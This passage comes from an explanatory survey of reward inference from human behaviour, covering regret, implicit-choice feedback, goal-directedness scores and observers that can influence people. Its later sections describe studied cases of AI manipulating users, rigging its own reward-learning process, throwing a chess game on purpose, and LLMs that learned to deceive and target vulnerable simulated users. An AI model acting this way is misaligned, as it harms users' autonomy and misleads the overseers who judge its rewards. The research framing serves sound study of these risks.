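Alice expected to win and lost, so an observer using this rule correctly concludes from her regret that she wants money. For a deterministic policy, the rule also excludes all three degenerate pairs, because their rewards give the same total on every run and no outcome can be worse than expected. However, it fails for the smoker, who got the cigarette they expected and regrets it anyway. An observer has to know which kind of regret a person is expressing before choosing a rule.

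A more basic difficulty is that saying "I regret that" is an action the policy already contains. Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces those words, so they are special evidence only if we assume that they report something. Part I acknowledges that someone must first define which behaviours count as regret and when to trust what people say, and that we would probably use introspection to do so. For example, we expect more honesty from a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer than from an insecure employee speaking in front of the whole office.

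### Statements and corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat what people say to a robot, and how they push it or switch it off, as choices that reveal a reward. For each type of feedback, the observer specifies a set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person could have chosen and a *grounding* $\psi$, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The person is then Boltzmann-rational over the options:

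$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)} .$$

Here $\xi$ is a run of the robot and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing and let it carry on, so pressing the switch is evidence that stopping where it was was better than whatever the robot was about to do. A push on the robot's arm is a choice among all possible pushes, and its grounding is the planned movement, smoothly changed to pass through the new position. The state of a room can also be evidence. If people could have crossed a clean carpet and didn't, a robot should probably avoid it too.

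The evidence from an instruction depends as much on what the person could have said instead as on the words themselves. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with staying still, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. Suppose the robot can stay still, walk around the water or walk through it, and the person can say either "stay still" or "do not go into the water". The grounding of an instruction is an even mixture of the runs that satisfy it. With $\beta = 4$ and a reward of 1 for the run the person wants, someone who wants the robot to walk around says "do not go into the water" 88% of the time, and someone who wants it to stay still says this 12% of the time. The instruction therefore favours walking around over staying still by more than 7 to 1.

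Jeon and colleagues also let the robot ask for the type of feedback it expects to be most informative. In their experiments, demonstrations worked best at first, then comparisons between two runs for fine-tuning.

Requiring $\beta$ to be positive fixes the sign of the reward in advance, as the same restriction did in Evans and colleagues' model. Consistent feedback also counts against the zero reward, under which all options are equally likely. But the model can't rule out a version of the greedy pair. If an evaluator regularly prefers longer answers because they look like more work, a sufficiently flexible reward will score longer answers higher.

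The observer can also get the set of options wrong. Suppose a robot carrying a cup is about to hit a table. Continuing is worth $-10$, switching the robot off is worth 0, and a small push that guides it past the table is worth 5. The owner doesn't know that pushing works, and switches the robot off. If the robot assumes that the owner also considered pushing, then with $\beta = 1$ the probability of being switched off is 0.7% under the true reward, but 99.3% under a reward that makes a successful delivery worth $-5$. The robot would therefore treat a single press of the switch as evidence, by 148 to 1, that the owner doesn't want the cup.

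This matters for Jeon and colleagues' suggestion that a robot should also learn from *which type* of feedback people choose. Doing so extracts more information from the same data, but only if the robot knows which types people were aware of. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

Several pieces of feedback can make this worse, because the observer multiplies their probabilities, assuming they are independent given the reward. If the owner switches the robot off three times because of the same ignorance, the robot treats each time as independent evidence, and the odds in favour of the wrong reward exceed three million to 1.

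### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

Another proposal is to score each reward by how well it explains a policy *as the pursuit of a goal*, and choose the reward with the highest score. If degenerate rewards explained behaviour only trivially, a good scoring method would give them low scores.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of explanation, following Dennett. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* approximately maximises a utility function. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case. A network in the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

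Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule. Their agents take a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another action otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If there are $k$ actions and always exactly one best action for utility $u$, and the system takes it $T_+$ times in $T$ steps, the probability of its actions is

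$$\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)^{T-T_+} \frac{1}{T+1} \binom{T}{T_+}^{-1}.$$

With two actions, this formula makes all-correct choices ($T_+ = T$) and all-wrong choices ($T_+ = 0$) equally likely, so $u$ and $-u$ tie in separate one-step choices. They tie because an $\varepsilon$ near 1 describes an agent that nearly always takes the wrong action. If we assume that $\varepsilon$ is below one half, ten correct choices favour $u$ over $-u$ by 2,047 to 1. With more than two actions, correct choices favour $u$ even without that assumption, because the agent can be wrong in several ways. With four actions, ten correct choices favour $u$ by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to 1.

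MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts a policy than random guessing does. For each average utility that some policy can attain, they find the most random policy that attains it. Call the set of these policies $\Pi_U$. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

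where the sum runs over decisions, $\pi'(D)$ is the probability of the action taken given what the agent knows, and $|D|$ is the number of options. In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

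MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any number except zero leaves the score unchanged. This includes $-1$, so "the mouse seeks cheese" and "the mouse tries to avoid cheese and usually fails" explain its behaviour equally well. As a remedy, they mention making the score negative when the policy does worse than random under $U$. This assumes that agents do better than chance, so it misjudges any agent that doesn't. For example, if a draught carries the smell of cheese to the wrong side and a hungry mouse follows it, the signed score classifies the mouse as avoiding cheese.

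The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score that compares the agent with other policies. In her 2022 proposal PreDCA, a utility function is more plausible if it is simple and if few policies do as well by it:

$$\text{score}(U) = \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P\left(V_U^{\pi'} \geq V_U^{\pi}\right)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the complexity of the utility function and $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random.

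The table compares all three scores on the two-button machine, using the policy in which the person presses $x$ first and then follows the display. For Orseau and colleagues' score, it gives the probability of the presses in two runs, $x0x1$ and $x1y0$. Kosoy's score is calculated without the simplicity factor, with $\pi'$ drawn uniformly from the 32 deterministic policies.

| Reward | Orseau and colleagues | MEG | Kosoy, without simplicity |
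|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the display | 1/20 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Mismatching the display | 1/120 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Pressing the same button twice | 1/80 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Zero | 1/80 | 0 | 1 |
| Greedy, $R_\pi$ | 1/5 | 1.39 | 8 |
| Negated greedy, $-R_\pi$ | 1/5 | 1.39 | 1 |

The greedy reward gets the highest value in every column, because no reward explains a policy better than one that pays for following it. Kosoy's score always separates it from its negative, since nothing does worse than $\pi$ by the standard of $-R_\pi$. The other two scores don't. (The formula of Orseau and colleagues does prefer matching to mismatching here, but only because both opening presses are equally good under either reward. A mismatcher would therefore have been right about every opening and wrong about every second press, and a single error rate fits such a mixed record badly.)

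So the greedy reward has to be ruled out on other grounds. Orseau and colleagues exclude it by choosing only four possible goals for their experiments: reaching a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, utility depends on a chosen target, whether the mouse gets the cheese, instead of on the mouse's movements. This works if the target leaves enough of the behaviour unexplained, but it also excludes people who care about their actions for their own sake, such as someone who keeps a promise regardless of the consequences.

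Preferring simple utility functions is a more general remedy, and it works better here than it did for planner-reward pairs. Orseau and colleagues don't count the planner's length in an agent's complexity, so a short goal such as winning at Go can be preferred to a greedy reward that lists every move. But this advantage comes from assuming in advance that the agent is approximately rational. They also note that under a simplicity prior that ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of a program that interprets agents.

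Kosoy's score has a similar weakness if its random policies are drawn by simplicity, regardless of computing time. A program that plans perfectly for $U$ needs only about $K(U)$ bits plus a constant $c$ for the planner. The probability in the denominator is therefore at least about $2^{-K(U)-c}$, and the score can't exceed about $2^c$ for any utility function. The greedy and zero rewards both score within a constant factor of 1. For the greedy reward, the complexity of the policy appears in both the numerator and the denominator and roughly cancels. For the zero reward, every policy does equally well. A sensible human reward can therefore score at most a constant factor higher than these two, however well it explains the person's behaviour. Limiting the computing time of the random policies could widen the gap, because a short program that plans perfectly may far exceed the limit.

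## When the observer can influence the person it learns from

Some observers in earlier sections could move walls or choose patrols, but none could change the person's goals or habits, as a company that recommends products can. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

### Three accounts of an overridden person

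A policy specifies what the person does in every situation, including those in which someone has manipulated or coerced them, so planners and rewards are enough to describe manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann add a switch to the environment. The observer sets it once, at the start, and it affects only the person's policy. When the switch is off, the person acts rationally for a reward $R$. When it is on, they perfectly maximise another reward $R'$, which the observer chooses.

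On the two-button machine, suppose the person wants the second press to match the display, and the switch is an advertisement that makes them press $x$ twice. Three planner-reward pairs fit this policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the advertisement did |
|---|---|---|
| Rational in both cases | Matching without the advertisement, pressing $x$ twice with it | Gave the person a new goal, which they pursue well |
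| Rational without the advertisement, ignores the reward with it | The same | Took control, but happened to make the person do what they now want |
| Rational without the advertisement, ignores the reward with it | Matching in both cases | Made the person act against what they still want |

The person's behaviour rules out the fourth combination, in which they are rational in both cases and always want to match, because the advertisement would then have no effect.

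Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to distinguish a new goal from an override. For a given compatible pair, an action overrides the person's reward if it puts them in a situation where their own policy has high regret under that reward. In the third account, the advertisement lowers the person's value from 1 to $\tfrac12$, so it is an override. In the first two, the regret is zero. But the observer must choose an account before using regret to classify the advertisement, and the behaviour fits all three.

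### Why an observer might override someone

Armstrong and Mindermann expect any sensible observer to give the changing reward a very low probability $\varepsilon$. Even so, a reward-maximising observer may gain by overriding the person. If it leaves a rational person alone, it expects $V_R^*$. If it installs $R'$, and the person then follows the policy $\pi'$, it expects

$$\varepsilon\, V_{R'}^* + (1-\varepsilon)\, V_R^{\pi'} .$$

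Overriding is better when

$$V_R^* - V_R^{\pi'} \;<\; \varepsilon \left(V_{R'}^* - V_R^{\pi'}\right).$$

The left side is the loss under the original goal. The observer can choose $R'$ to make this loss small and the new goal easy to achieve.

For example, suppose the person wants the final display to show 1. Neither button can influence the display, so their value is always $\tfrac12$. An advertisement that makes them want to press $x$ twice, with a reward of 1 for doing so, raises the observer's expected value to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon$, which is an increase for any positive $\varepsilon$. If the new goal could be worth 1,000, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would justify sacrificing the original goal completely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

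The regret definition doesn't count the first of these advertisements as an override, because the display shows 1 just as often as before. But someone who cared about the display now cares about a button, and regret doesn't account for a person's interest in keeping their own goals.

The incentive is stronger if the person makes mistakes. Someone who matches the display nine times out of ten has a value of 0.9. An observer could raise that value to 1 by turning them into a perfect matcher, even if it were already certain of the reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that a robot serving human preferences should sometimes disobey an irrational human. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would take control away from the person.

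They also acknowledge that their model has no natural baseline. It compares each action with the best one available, so an observer that could perfect the person but doesn't is also responsible for regret, and leaving people alone can count as overriding them. They say the model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

### Influenceable and riggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study a learner that acts while it is still working out its reward. The actions in a history now belong to the learner. They define a *learning process* $\rho$ by the probabilities $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ that it gives to each reward after each complete history. The learner tries to do well by whatever reward it ends up with, so its policy $\pi$ has the value

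$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n),$$

where $\xi$ is its prior over environments. Its actions affect this value in two ways, by changing what happens and by changing the reward that judges it.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on the environment, so that the learner can discover it but not change it. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward in each environment $\mu$, with

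$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

A process is *unriggable* if the learner cannot change the average of the rewards it may end up with. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after a complete history. From every partial history $h_m$, the expected value

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because a learner that is only discovering a fact can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

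Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is easier, so the child gets 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, whichever parent it asks. The child's prior about the parents determines what kind of learning process this is.

| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Process |
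|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the correct career is a fact about the world that either parent will reveal. Under the third, the child already knows what each parent would say, so it chooses its own reward by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask its mother.

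It is less obvious that the process is influenceable under the second prior. If it weren't, each combination of answers would have its own fixed probabilities for the two rewards. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the child certain of the banker reward, so that reward must be correct in every combination consistent with her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, the father's answer requires the doctor reward to be correct. Both can't be correct, so in this case the reward depends on whom the child asks. The child doesn't know the answers in advance, so it can't use this to favour one career.

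A child that rigs its learning process will also give up reward to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whether it is learning to be a banker or a doctor. Asking the father is then better for a banker (10 instead of 9) and better for a doctor (1 instead of 0). The child still asks its mother, because her answer leads to 9 as a banker, while the father's leads to 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward.

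The child has chosen which answer to hear. This differs from unidentifiability because either parent's answer fully determines the reward. A researcher who checked only whether the final data determined a unique reward would therefore miss this problem. Knowing the person's planner exactly wouldn't help either, since both parents answer honestly.

### Throwing a chess game

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments, that makes the same predictions about observations and has the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

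The uninfluenceable version may involve strange rewards. For the child's second prior, the reward must be $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ if both parents would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor rewards. If both would say "doctor", the two rewards change places, and if the parents would disagree, it is the average of $R_B$ and $R_D$. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and the average over the two cases is

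$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B .$$

The averages come out right, although no parent ever recommended a career with a negative weight on medicine.

An unriggable learning process can still let a learner reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black. The program's reward is 1 if its own side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has probability $\tfrac12$, with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing to a competitive opponent is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap and loses on purpose.

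The theorem implies that throwing the game is also optimal for some uninfluenceable process, so a reward that the learner cannot change may still be wrong.

### Rewards the learner would have found

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use counterfactuals to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell a learner to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The learner can write in a reward that is easy to maximise. Suppose we instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if we had never switched it on. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what that reward would have been.

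Formally, we choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the reward in each environment by what the original process would have concluded under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The learner's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula.

They tested this on a 4-by-3 grid version of the career example. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker reward gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. A standard learner adopts the first answer it receives, and gives each reward a probability of $\tfrac12$ until then. The counterfactual learner has a default policy of walking to the mother, so it treats whichever reward she would name as correct. The table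 gives the results of the policies the two learners found.

| What the parents would say | Standard learner, by its own estimate | Standard learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

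In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because the process doesn't count the answer until she gives it. In the second, it knows that asking anyone would leave it with the less rewarding career, so it never asks and goes for the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

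The counterfactual learner does at least as well as the standard learner in every row, partly because of how the experiment defines a correct answer. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct because the default policy asks her. If the default policy had asked the father, the standard learner would have been right every time in the third row. The default policy therefore determines whose answer counts as correct, and we can't learn from the experiment which default to choose.

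The method also requires developers to define terms like "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for the learner to work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing manipulation conflicts with letting people correct mistakes.

### People whose goals really change

The child's reward is uncertain until a parent answers, but a person's goals can also change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the reward depend on the person's cognitive state, which the AI's actions can change. The AI influences the person when it causes their rewards to develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

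In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and gives it a reward of $-100$. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure a reward of 100. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he experiences them gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommender systems that maximise total clicks. Shortening the planning horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

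Using Bob's initial reward would also protect him, unless he started out as a conspiracy theorist, in which case the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also consider judging each step by the reward the person would have had at that time without the AI, which resembles the counterfactual method, but they show that this can fail too. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. Without the assistant he would keep his ambition, so the assistant is judged by that ambition, which it cannot influence. It therefore pushes him into poetry, which changes him and makes him miserable.

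They compared eight objectives and found that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious requires the AI's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward the person could come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence, so the structure of the problem may not determine whether the influence is good or bad. The advertisement raised the same difficulty, because learning to love opera would fit the same three accounts.

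Simulations suggest that language models can learn to influence people when training rewards it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so the problem would be hard to notice in an average over users. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what this kind of training can reward but is weaker evidence of how often it would affect real people.

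Researchers can also influence people deliberately to make inference easier. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's answers fit the planner that the learner assumes, rather than finding a planner that fits the person. In one experiment, the learned rewards improved when the question was reworded to encourage people to judge behaviour by how much it changed the expected return. Rewording it to encourage judgements based on regret didn't help consistently. The rewording is meant to change how people answer, but an observer who sees only the answers can't confirm that their goals stayed the same.

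Even ordinary questions may influence the person answering them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they heard its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. They argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so no observer can be fully passive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers populations instead of individuals, and warns that a system closely matched to people's past preferences will fit them increasingly poorly as society changes.

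Kanwal and Tran consider Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective too conservative, and propose limiting influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their sketch, a system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being subject to several constraints. One is that the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly prefer that things had gone differently. This constraint alone would allow the system to convert Bob, since by the end he is glad of it. The proposal therefore also needs a limit on how far the system may change someone's preferences, and a person's behaviour can't determine what that limit should be.
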